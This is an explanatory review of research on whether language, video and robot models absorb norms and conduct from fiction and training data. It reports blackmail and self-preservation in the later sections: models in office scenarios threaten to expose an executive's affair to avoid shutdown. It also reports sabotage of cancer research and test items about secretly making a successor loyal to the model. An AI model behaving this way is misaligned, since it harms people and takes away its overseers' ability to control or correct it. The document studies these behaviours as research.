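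This may be true of a culture's stories as a whole, but it is doubtful for some kinds of scene. Color of Change found that the heroes of crime series often break the rules, so the most common way to question a suspect on television may well be a bad one. Riedl also expected machines to learn from seeing villains punished, but the National Television Violence Study found that most violent scenes showed no punishment.

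*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) notes that stories may lack the detail needed for complex behaviour such as driving. Video would supply more detail, but Riedl told the Atlanta radio station WABE at the time that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films.

### A comic that labels its own examples

Most stories don't state which of their characters' acts are right. Al Nahian, Frazier, Riedl and Harrison found one that does in *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two boys face the same everyday situations, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus never does.

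*Learning Norms from Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2020) used 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, with the boys' names replaced by pronouns. The researchers labeled every sentence about Gallant normative, meaning in line with social norms, and every sentence about Goofus non-normative. They trained four classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the rest. Two of the classifiers, BERT and XLNet, had already been trained on large amounts of general text.

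The team also tested the classifiers on two other sources. *Plotto* is a 1928 handbook of plot ideas for writers, from which they removed the openly racist and misogynistic entries. The other source was fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who*. Five online workers labelled each sentence, and the team discarded those on which the workers disagreed too much, leaving 555 from *Plotto* and 445 from the summaries. The percentages of correct answers were:

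| Classifier | Comic | *Plotto*, untrained on it | *Plotto*, after training on it | Science fiction, untrained on it | Science fiction, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 83.9 |
| DPCNN | 75.4 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 68.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 51.1 | 64.1 |

BERT scored 90.8% on the comic, compared with 81.8% for 20 people. But BERT had first been trained on half of the comic, and the right answer was whichever boy the artists had chosen. Before this training, BERT scored 61.4%.

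The 74.1% on *Plotto* is less impressive than it looks, because one label was much more common than the other. The paper doesn't give the proportions, but they follow from its other figures. Precision ($P$) is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of truly positive sentences that it finds. If a share $\pi$ of the sentences is positive, then

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

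BERT's precision was 0.494 and its recall 0.535, which gives $\pi \approx 0.26$. A program that always gave the other label would also have scored about 74%. BERT had still learned something, since its answers correlated at 0.34 with the workers' labels. On the science fiction, XLNet scored 73.1%, well above the roughly 63% that constant guessing would score.

The labels also mixed two kinds of norm. The team asked the online workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to an injunctive one. The magazine, by contrast, disapproves of Goofus's misdeeds however common they are.

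The comic is an easy case because each sentence is labeled as acceptable or unacceptable behavior, and the two boys face the same situation, which makes the difference in their conduct clear. Preschool children who missed the moral of a cartoon had no such help, and police dramas don't label a detective's shove as wrong. The classifiers also judged each sentence alone, although whether an act is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. The comic's norms are American, and swapping the labels would train a classifier to prefer Goofus, as Al Nahian and his colleagues point out.

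*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used the classifier trained on the comic to steer agents towards normative conduct while they pursued a task in text-based games. The classifier can assess the agent's actions because text games describe events in words. The agent needs no new human demonstrations for each game, but it inherits the classifier's mistakes, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give good conduct relative to finishing the task. *Highlights* has since allowed researchers to release the comic's text, according to *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025).

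### Manners in American and Chinese television

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether models that take video as input can recognise norms in television scenes. The 15-second clips came from four American series (*Suits*, *The Office*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*) and four comparable Chinese ones. Most of the norms concerned conversation, such as how to greet, thank or criticise someone.

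Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro generated a norm for each clip, a label for whether a character had followed or broken it, and supporting evidence from the words and body language. Three people who had grown up in the relevant culture then checked each result. They changed 18% to 26% of the details for the American series and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones. All three agreed on 54% of the American items but on only 14% of the Chinese ones. For the final test, the team kept 542 items on which it could establish agreement, in some cases after asking two more people.

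The team then tested seven smaller models with publicly available parameters on whether a character had followed or broken a given norm. The models were scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer and averages the two results, so a model cannot do well by giving only the more common answer. The best scores were 71.5 out of 100 on the American clips and 64.9 on the Chinese ones, achieved by different models.

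Characters followed the norm in 63.7% of the American items and 82.9% of the Chinese ones. A model that always answered "followed" would score zero for violations, so its macro F1 would be

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2 \times 0.637}{1 + 0.637} \approx 0.389 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2 \times 0.829}{1 + 0.829} \approx 0.453$$

LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it probably gave that answer almost every time. Two other models scored even lower on the Chinese clips.

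When a character followed the norm, the models' odds of answering correctly were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. The researchers found no such difference for violations, perhaps because there were fewer of them. The models were worse at citing gestures and expressions than speech. A larger version of one model did no better at the basic task than a medium-sized one.

The models relied more on the transcript for American clips than for Chinese ones. On American clips, one model scored 69.4 from the transcript alone and 71.5 with the video added. On Chinese clips, it scored 42.5 from the transcript, 61.5 from the video and 56.4 from both. The researchers suggest that Chinese speakers convey more without words, or that the software transcribed Chinese less accurately.

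Varimalla and colleagues assume that scripted television reflects real expectations. Cultivation researchers questioned that assumption, which is more plausible for handshakes than for arrests. The high share of followed norms gives some support to Riedl's view that stories mostly show approved conduct, but only for manners. That share doesn't measure how often television characters behave well, because Gemini chose which norms to list. Gemini's first proposals may also have influenced the people who checked them.

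Varimalla and colleagues mention other recent tests by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), on norms in physical situations, and by Mathur and colleagues (2025), on social reasoning in video. VideoNorms itself tests how a model judges other people's conduct but does not test the model's own conduct.

### HAL's choices and Gemini's

*SciFi-Benchmark* is about how a machine itself should act in situations from fiction. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Gemini list 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 scientific books, and recall moments when a machine made an important decision. Gemini then wrote 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. In one question, based on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let another back in.

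The main results come from a much smaller set of 264 answers to 51 questions, drawn from six works. Three people judged the answers, and the results count only the 189 on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched their judgments 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time without written rules, and up to 95.8% with a "constitution", a list of rules for it to apply.

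The 21.2% figure describes the plots of the six works, which include *The Terminator* and *2001*. A machine that makes sensible decisions gives a writer less of a story to tell. The figure is not an estimate of how real machines behave, or of how a model trained on these films would behave.

The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% is also hard to interpret, because the question changed. Gemini was asked whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, but whether the answer broke the rules when it had one. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the second question is usually easier. Much of the gain may have come from this change, since even a one-line constitution to do what is best for humanity raised the score to 91.0%.

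Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, amended once by Gemini, scored highest of 182 constitutions on the same 189 answers, though picking a winner this way tends to favour a lucky one. The original Three Laws got about nine fewer answers right, scoring 91.0%. Constitutions that Gemini derived from science fiction did nearly as well as the amended laws, reaching 94.2%.

### Knowing a norm and following it

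Sermanet and colleagues also told Gemini to swap its understanding of good and bad. Without a constitution, its agreement with people fell to 23.3%, below the 52.4% expected from random answers. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it can distinguish the answers people prefer, so the instruction reversed Gemini's answers without removing what it had learned about the norms.

The instruction had much less effect with some constitutions. Agreement fell to 45.0% with the amended Three Laws, but stayed at 92.3% with a set of 128 rules more than 300,000 characters long. Sermanet and colleagues think specific rules help because a model can check them without deciding what is good. For example, Gemini can tell whether a robot has left a fenced area even when Gemini has reversed the meanings of "good" and "bad".

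These results all concern judgements on written answers. Gemini did not control HAL's ship and had no task that leaving the astronaut outside would speed up. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that their data challenge the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The data cannot challenge it, because the thesis allows for a machine that fully understands what people want but pursues something else, and such a machine could score 100% on this test.

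The Pharmacy World agent followed a norm against stealing because honest behaviour earned it more reward, but it had no idea that stealing was wrong. Gemini could recognise the norm but had no opportunity in the test to follow or break it.

The same distinction matters for an agent built on a video model. Watching thousands of police dramas might teach the model to recognise, as viewers do, when a detective breaks the rules. Whether the agent itself would break them depends on how its policy uses that knowledge and on what later training rewards. Testing this requires a task in which breaking a norm would help the agent, without a question that reveals its conduct is being tested. Some experiments that train language models on stories about AI come closer to such a test because they measure what the models do afterwards.

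## What video models watch and how they come to act, from 2022

How much an agent could learn from fiction depends first on how much fiction its video model was trained on. Few developers publish this, so the evidence comes mostly from leaked documents, tests of finished models and a handful of technical reports.

### Subtitles, leaks and lookalikes

The best-documented case concerns text. In 2024 Reisner, a reporter for *The Atlantic*, revealed that Apple, Anthropic and other companies had trained AI systems on dialogue from films and television. The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* puts the dataset at about 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) shows that it also includes nonfiction, such as films by Ken Burns and episodes of the BBC's *Panorama*. A language model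 could learn from these subtitles what a detective says to a suspect, but it could learn that the detective shoved the suspect only if someone mentioned it.

Evidence about video is less complete. In 2024, a leaked spreadsheet from Runway, which makes video generators, listed thousands of YouTube videos and some pirated films. 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* reports that this was training data for Runway's Gen-3 model. According to iMEdD Lab, the collection also included hundreds of *New York Times* cooking videos tagged "scrambling eggs". The leak is strong evidence that Runway used films, but it doesn't show how many hours of each source went into the model.

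A leak from Nvidia the same year is weaker evidence. The company was collecting footage for a video model called Cosmos, and a former employee quoted in 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* said that staff were asked to scrape Netflix. TechSpot says Nvidia did download from Netflix, but Proof News' *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model*, which draws on many internal messages, found only that staff had discussed doing so. Nvidia certainly wanted films, since Willison (2024) quotes an update that put "cinematic" footage among the next week's priorities and a message calling movies "a good source of data". Members of Nvidia's humanoid robot group helped to collect the footage, so its contents matter for robots too.

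The evidence about what OpenAI's Sora was trained on comes from what it can generate. In 2025 the *Washington Post* made hundreds of clips with it, and Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quotes the findings at length. Sora produced close imitations of Netflix shows, cartoon characters and the opening logos of Hollywood studios. Gizmodo describes one clip that resembled the series *Wednesday* down to the font and the lead actress. Netflix said it had not supplied anything, and OpenAI said only that it had used publicly available and licensed data.

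Researchers told the *Post* that such likenesses suggest some version of the originals was in the training data. That version could be a trailer or a fan-uploaded clip. A model may also need only a little footage of a famous show to produce a recognisable likeness, so the tests show almost nothing about how much of the training data was fiction.

### What two developers disclosed

Skywork AI, which makes a film generator, is unusually open about its sources. *SkyReels-V2* (SkyReels Team, 2025) describes a collection of more than 280,000 films and 800,000 television episodes from over 120 countries, estimated to total more than 6.2 million hours. That is nearly six hours a title, so some of the "episodes" may be whole series. Most of the model's training data came from films and television, and the last stage of pretraining used no user-generated video. The share of fiction is probably large,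 but the exact figure is unknown because television includes news and documentaries.

Skywork also filtered out surveillance footage and "meaningless" videos, which it defines as having no coherent narrative or visual purpose. This makes sense for a company that wants attractive films, but in the selection formula for reporting bias, such filtering gives uneventful real life a weight close to zero.

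Nvidia published a breakdown of its training footage in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The company started with about 20 million hours of raw video and aimed for a mix of 20% nature, 16% hand movements and object handling, 16% navigation, 11% driving and 10% human activity. First-person video, camera movements, computer-rendered scenes and miscellaneous footage made up the rest. Nvidia removed animation and video game footage because their movements can be unrealistic.

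The breakdown has no category for film or television, but the clips may still include some. The categories describe what a clip shows, so a car chase from a thriller would count as driving. The breakdown therefore puts no upper limit on how much of the footage could be fiction. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a later model in the same family, trained on 347.7 million clips, which the company again sorted by content.

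Both companies cut their footage wherever the shot changes, so the detective's chase, the arrest and the interrogation would reach the model as separate clips. Nvidia's 2025 pipeline also discarded clips under two seconds and split those over a minute. The model could learn how a man moves when somebody shoves him against a wall, but it would have little chance to learn that a confession follows. A model trained this way probably learns the gestures and reactions of film much better than its scripts.

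Cleaning the footage also removes cues that could help a model tell drama from real life. Skywork crops out subtitles, channel logos and black borders. In a later stage of training *Cosmos 3*, Nvidia removed background music unless the clip showed somebody playing an instrument. For its 2025 model, Nvidia replaced each video's original text with captions describing what was visible, so a title that identified the clip as drama would have been lost. The developers had good reasons for this cleaning, such as keeping channel logos out of generated clips. Lighting and camera work still distinguish many dramas, but less reliably than the removed cues.

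### Footage of ordinary work

Some robot developers are moving towards very different material. For *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 44,711 hours of first-person video, recorded by people wearing cameras as they did everyday tasks. Nearly all of it came from a crowdsourced collection filmed in homes, shops, factories, schools and offices. Another 829 hours came from a public dataset recorded with Apple headsets, and 55 hours came from the researchers' laboratory.

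This footage wasn't written to hold an audience, and it shows far more folding and wiping than a film would. But it is still selective, because people presumably don't have family arguments while recording a chore for a dataset. A model would therefore learn little from it about how people behave in an argument.

Gao and colleagues built DreamDojo from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing Nvidia model, so first-person video was not its only training material. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), the developers of Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained it on general video as well as material chosen for robots and vehicles. Any fiction in that general video came before the 44,711 hours of first-person video, and it is not known how much of the fiction's influence remained afterwards.

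Other projects also combine a general video model with footage of ordinary human activity. For *Cosmos 3*, Nvidia added 61,300 hours of video paired with records of movement. Two-thirds of this was first-person footage of people using their hands, and only 5,400 hours showed robots. Robot recordings are expensive because somebody usually has to operate the machine.

### Working out the actions

A clip of a hand lifting a cup doesn't show the commands that moved the hand or what would have happened if it had moved the other way. According to the *Cosmos 3* report, training on video alone taught the model to continue likely motion but not to predict the results of different actions.

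The internet has a huge amount of video of people playing Minecraft, but almost none of it records which keys they pressed. In 2022, OpenAI worked around this in a project called Video PreTraining. It paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, then used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result of the action.

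The inverse dynamics model, which had learned from contractors' data to link pictures to keys, then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with its guesses at the players' actions. From these labels, OpenAI trained a policy to choose the next action from past frames alone. The policy imitated what players usually do, such as chopping down trees and making tools from the wood. OpenAI then trained it further to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes, by rewarding it for obtaining the items needed.

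Nobody in a film or a kitchen is pressing keys, so Gao and colleagues had software invent its own codes for movement. An encoder looks at two successive frames, $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$, and compresses the difference into a short list of numbers, $\hat{a}$, called a latent action. A decoder then has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and $\hat{a}$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(f_{t+1} \mid \hat{a}, f_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\!\left(q(\hat{a} \mid f_t, f_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\hat{a})\right)$$

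The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the frame. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes putting too much information into the code $\hat{a}$. The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so it comes to represent mainly what moved. The model produced similar codes for people and robots making the same movement.

DreamDojo learned to predict video from these codes, and further training on a robot's own recordings replaced them with real commands. Training on the human videos without the codes also taught the model some physics, but it responded less well to commands afterwards. The finished model predicts what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. A human operator or a planning program has to choose the movement, based on a goal that the video did not supply, and a wrong prediction could lead the planning program to the wrong choice.

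### Acting out a generated clip

Another method uses the video model to propose the behaviour. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* traces this method to UniPi, a 2023 system that generated a video of a task being done and then inferred the actions from it. The idea did not spread at first because few laboratories could afford to train a video generator, but researchers can now download a trained one and adapt it.

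In January 2026, 1X (2026), which makes a humanoid robot called NEO, described a system of this kind. It runs in the following steps:

1. A person types an instruction, and NEO's camera supplies a picture of the scene.
2. A video model generates five seconds of NEO carrying out the instruction, which takes 11 seconds.
3. An inverse dynamics model spends another second working out the movements that would produce the clip.
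4. NEO makes those movements.

1X took a video model trained on web footage and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of data from the NEO robot. The inverse dynamics model needed 400 hours of robot data, which could include random movements because the model only has to learn how movements look. NEO managed some two-handed tasks that were missing from its robot data, so the video had apparently taught the system more than how objects move. NEO failed every time at pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face.

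The goal here comes from the instruction, but only if the video model follows it. When 1X typed "pull tissue", the model sometimes generated a clip of NEO picking up the whole box. NEO almost never succeeded when it acted out such bad clips. When the system generated eight clips and 1X used the best one, success at this task rose from 30% to 45%. A person or another model has to judge which clip is best, and that judgment also brings in a preference from outside the video.

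### Video and actions from one model

A world action model predicts future video and the robot's actions together. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) contrasts this with the more common vision-language-action model, which goes straight from pictures and an instruction to actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a world action model called DreamZero from a 14-billion-parameter video generator and about 500 hours of recordings of a robot under human control. They divide its task into two parts:

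$$\pi(v, a \mid h, c, q) = \pi(v \mid h, c, q)\;\pi(a \mid h, v, q)$$

Here $h$ is the camera footage so far, $c$ is the instruction, $q$ is the position of the robot's joints, $v$ is the future video and $a$ is the robot's actions. The instruction appears only in the first factor on the right, so in this formula it affects the actions only by changing the predicted video. DreamZero predicts both the video and the actions in one network, so the two steps are less separate in practice.

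The experiments suggest that the formula is a fair description. Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it generated, which the robot carried out faithfully. On familiar kinds of task in new places, DreamZero made 62.2% of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On new tasks, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The rival models often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction, so defaulting to a familiar action is not limited to models trained on video.

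Ye and colleagues also found direct evidence that watching video can change what a robot does. They added either 12 minutes of video of people performing new tasks, with no record of the movements, or 20 minutes of video of another robot. Either addition raised the score for progress on new tasks by more than 42% relative to the original. The videos demonstrated skills chosen for the test tasks, so the result shows that video without action labels can affect a policy, but not that a policy picks up norms from drama.

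| System | What the video supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | What players usually do next | Contractors' key presses; rewards for making tools |
| DreamDojo, 2026 | How a scene changes when somebody moves | Robot recordings; an operator or planner with a goal |
| 1X's system, 2026 | How people, objects and NEO are likely to move | A typed instruction; robot recordings; sometimes a choice between clips |
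| DreamZero, 2026 | What the camera is likely to see next | An instruction; human-controlled robot demonstrations |

Some world action models don't generate video when in use. Nvidia's overview describes Fast-WAM, which learns from video prediction but chooses actions without generating a clip. This makes it several times faster, and in simulations it performs about as well as a comparable model. However, a person has no clip to check before the robot moves.

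### Clearing the table during an argument

Suppose a family has told its robot to clear the table after dinner. Anna and her father are still sitting there, arguing, and she has half a plate of food left when she stands up. In a film she would quite likely be storming out, but at home she may only be getting the salt.

The robot's video model now predicts the next few seconds. If it learned about family arguments mostly from drama, it may generate a clip in which Anna leaves and the robot takes her plate. If it learned about them from footage of ordinary homes, it is more likely to generate one in which the robot collects the empty dishes and leaves hers alone. Both clips fit the instruction "Clear the table," so the training footage determines which one the model is likely to generate.

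A more specific instruction could. For each possible clip $v$, given the scene $s$ and the instruction $c$,

$$P(v \mid s, c) = \frac{P(v \mid s)\,P(c \mid v, s)}{\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid s)\,P(c \mid v', s)}$$

$P(v \mid s)$ is how likely the model considers the clip without an instruction, and $P(c \mid v, s)$ is how well the instruction describes it. Say the drama-trained model gives a 40% chance to the clip in which the robot takes the plate, and the home-trained model gives it 5%. These figures are invented. "Clear the table" describes both outcomes equally well and leaves the chances at 40% and 5%. The family now says, "Clear the table, but leave Anna's plate." If this describes the second outcome 90 times as well as the first, the drama-trained model's chance of taking the plate falls to

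$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 90} \approx 0.7\%$$

For the home-trained model, it falls to about 0.06%. Both robots would almost certainly leave the plate. DreamZero uses a common technique to strengthen the instruction's influence further: it makes each prediction with and without the instruction and uses the difference.

The instruction overrides the film's influence on what the robot does with the plate, but it doesn't correct the model's expectation about Anna. The robot may still predict that she is leaving and move its arm through the space where she is about to sit down again. New camera images can correct this quickly. DreamZero plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and then replaces its predicted frames with real ones, so a wrong prediction does the most harm when the first movement is hard to undo.

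The calculation also assumes that the model follows instructions well, which Mei and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of video models in robotics. Learned expectations can override what is in the picture. For Nvidia's overview, the author gave Google's Veo 3.1 a photograph of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever. Veo turned the arm's two-pronged gripper into a four-fingered hand. The author attributes this to what the model had learned from video in general. No known study has traced a robot's mistake to film footage in the same way.

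Later training on robot recordings would correct some of a model's expectations but not others. Nearly all of 1X's recordings of NEO show it picking things up and putting them down. A model can learn from them what NEO's hands look like and how far its arms reach, but little about what people do when they argue. It would still depend on the footage it was trained on earlier for that.

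## Controlled tests of what stories do to a model's conduct, 2025 to 2026

The controlled experiments on how stories change a model's conduct all use language models, not video models. They have an advantage over television research because the researchers choose what the model reads. They can train two models that differ in one respect and compare their behavior, which is impossible with children.

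### Four models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves the way AI behaves in its training data. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from ordinary web text.

The baseline model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the filtered model, software removed documents that discussed AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent machines such as the film computer HAL. This took out about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% extra, made up of documents written by other AI systems. One model's extra documents showed an AI acting badly when faced with a difficult choice, and the other's showed an AI acting well.

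The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each offering two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it serves a goal the AI's developers or users would reject. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were held out, so any effect on them had to come from generalising.

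The percentages of misaligned choices were:

| Data about AI | Covered situations | Held-out situations | Covered, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

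Good examples had by far the clearest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in situations the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% in situations they didn't. Bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51% in covered situations and made no difference in the others.

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the baseline's 45% is close to having no preference. Part of that could come from a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose by position would score exactly 50%. If a model chooses by position on a share $b$ of the questions, and chooses the misaligned action at rate $m$ on the rest, its score is

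$$0.5\,b + (1-b)\,m$$

The baseline had the strongest habit of this kind. With most wordings, though, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so $b$ was at most about 0.2. At that value, a model with the filtered model's rate of 31% would score about 35%, so position can explain only a small part of the gap between 31% and 45%.

Along with science fiction, the filter removed factual discussion of AI, including research on how AI systems deceive people, so its success doesn't show that science fiction was to blame. On personality questions, the filtered model's answers moved closer to random guessing, probably because its training data contained so little about how an AI behaves.

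### After post-training

The researchers gave all the models the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples still did much better, at 12% against the baseline's 41%. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

Post-training made little difference to the baseline. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, while the researchers tested for deception and seeking power. Large developers now use longer and better-targeted training, which might close more of the gap. The good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained it on a narrow set of harmful answers.

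Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, 27% against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad conduct represents it more distinctly, which gives later training a clearer target. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic text.

If that is right, timing matters a great deal. Bad examples that came only at the end of pretraining raised misaligned choices to 74%, and that model was still worse than the baseline after post-training. But the model given bad examples throughout began to improve late in pretraining, even though the proportion of bad examples had not changed, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

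Each model also comes from a single training run, because a run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The paper's error bars show variation between question wordings, not between training runs. A six-point difference, like that between 45% and 51%, could easily be due to chance, but a drop from 45% to 9% almost certainly isn't, especially as good examples had a similar effect whenever the researchers added them.

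### Good examples that were only stories

The extra documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and most of them explicitly described what the AI did and why. To test fiction alone, Tice and colleagues made two collections of stories. One had 5,219 texts, mostly classics rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a made-up symbol.

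Neither collection did nearly as well as the main documents. The stories may have contained too little relevant material, since much of a novel describes scenery and other characters' affairs. Their AI characters also faced milder problems than the ones in the test, and a small model may not be able to generalize from loyalty on a raft to honesty about its successor. Or the main documents may simply have worked so well because they resembled the test questions.

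The model trained on stories about the symbol made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline when the prompt told it that it was that character. This is consistent with a model learning a character's conduct from fiction and applying it when asked to be that character, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stories. The researchers had also filtered this model's data, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

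All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and as with SciFi-Benchmark, the model's choices had no consequences. A model that has only been pretrained and answers as "an AI" is in effect predicting what an AI would do, much as a viewer predicts a villain's next move. Tice and colleagues note that their models were too weak for realistic tasks with tools.

### Blackmail and a change of name

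Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar problem with models that could use tools. In 2025 it tested models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. In one, the model handles a company's email, which shows that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Models from across the industry, including Claude 4, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

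Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the misconduct. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, some other part of the later training might have rewarded it, or safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the office scenarios let it act. More safety training also kept improving the models' behaviour, which it should not have done if it were causing the misconduct.

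In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Safety training had apparently taught good conduct partly as something Claude does, so the model applied less of it when playing another character.

The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AI characters in general. They used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that present chosen facts or conduct, in this case 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories. In each story, an AI behaved in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. The stories were not about blackmail or anything like the tests. A model trained on the stories and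 then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations.

A larger collection, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, worked better, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a comparison of mixtures with and without about 12,000 of the stories, adding them cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits of training on these documents persisted through later training by reward.

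Many of these 12,000 stories were about an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation, setting limits or coping with its own mistakes. A narrator could describe what the character was thinking, which is awkward in an example chat. Kutasov and colleagues believe this helped, but they say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work just as well.

### Shown and inferred

These experiments show that adding stories about well-behaved AI can improve a model's conduct in situations the stories don't describe. They don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction and check whether it still blackmailed Kyle. They say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

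A remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. Their most efficient treatment contained no stories, only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem and the AI gives a careful answer. In three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. That reduction doesn't show that a lack of such conversations had caused the misbehaviour.

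The model improved much more when its training examples explained good behaviour as well as showing it. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down temptations very like those in the tests, and the rate fell from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This may partly explain why narrated stories help, and why Tice and colleagues' documents, which gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option, worked better than their stories.

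The two teams' results on stories are otherwise hard to reconcile. Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of stories about kindly AI companions, more than 60 times as many as in Anthropic's first collection, and found little benefit. Anthropic's models were far more capable, its stories followed a single account of good character, and its tests let the model act. Any of these could explain the difference. The Anthropic comparison also lacks a control model trained on as many stories with no AI in them, so some of the benefit may have come from training on more fiction of any kind.

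### The persona account

Behind both projects is the idea that a pretrained model can play many characters, or personas, each with its own typical behaviour. Text on the internet comes from millions of people and their inventions, and a model that predicts it well has to work out who is speaking. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the usual choice. One way to write the probability of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

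$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(a \mid k, s)$$

where $k$ runs over the characters that the model might play. Suppose that a treacherous film computer would blackmail Kyle 80% of the time and a careful assistant 2% of the time. If the email drama makes the film computer 60% likely, the model blackmails him with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 49\%$$

If stories about good AI reduce the film computer's share to 20%, the probability falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the shares in a real model.

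On this account, adding good characters to the training data can help even if the bad ones remain, which fits what Tice and colleagues found. The account also explains the effect of the name, since "Claude" points to the assistant more than a random name does. And it explains why training on chats didn't carry over fully to a drama about email. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on the constitution, a model gave somewhat different answers when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, a further sign that the model and its character can differ.

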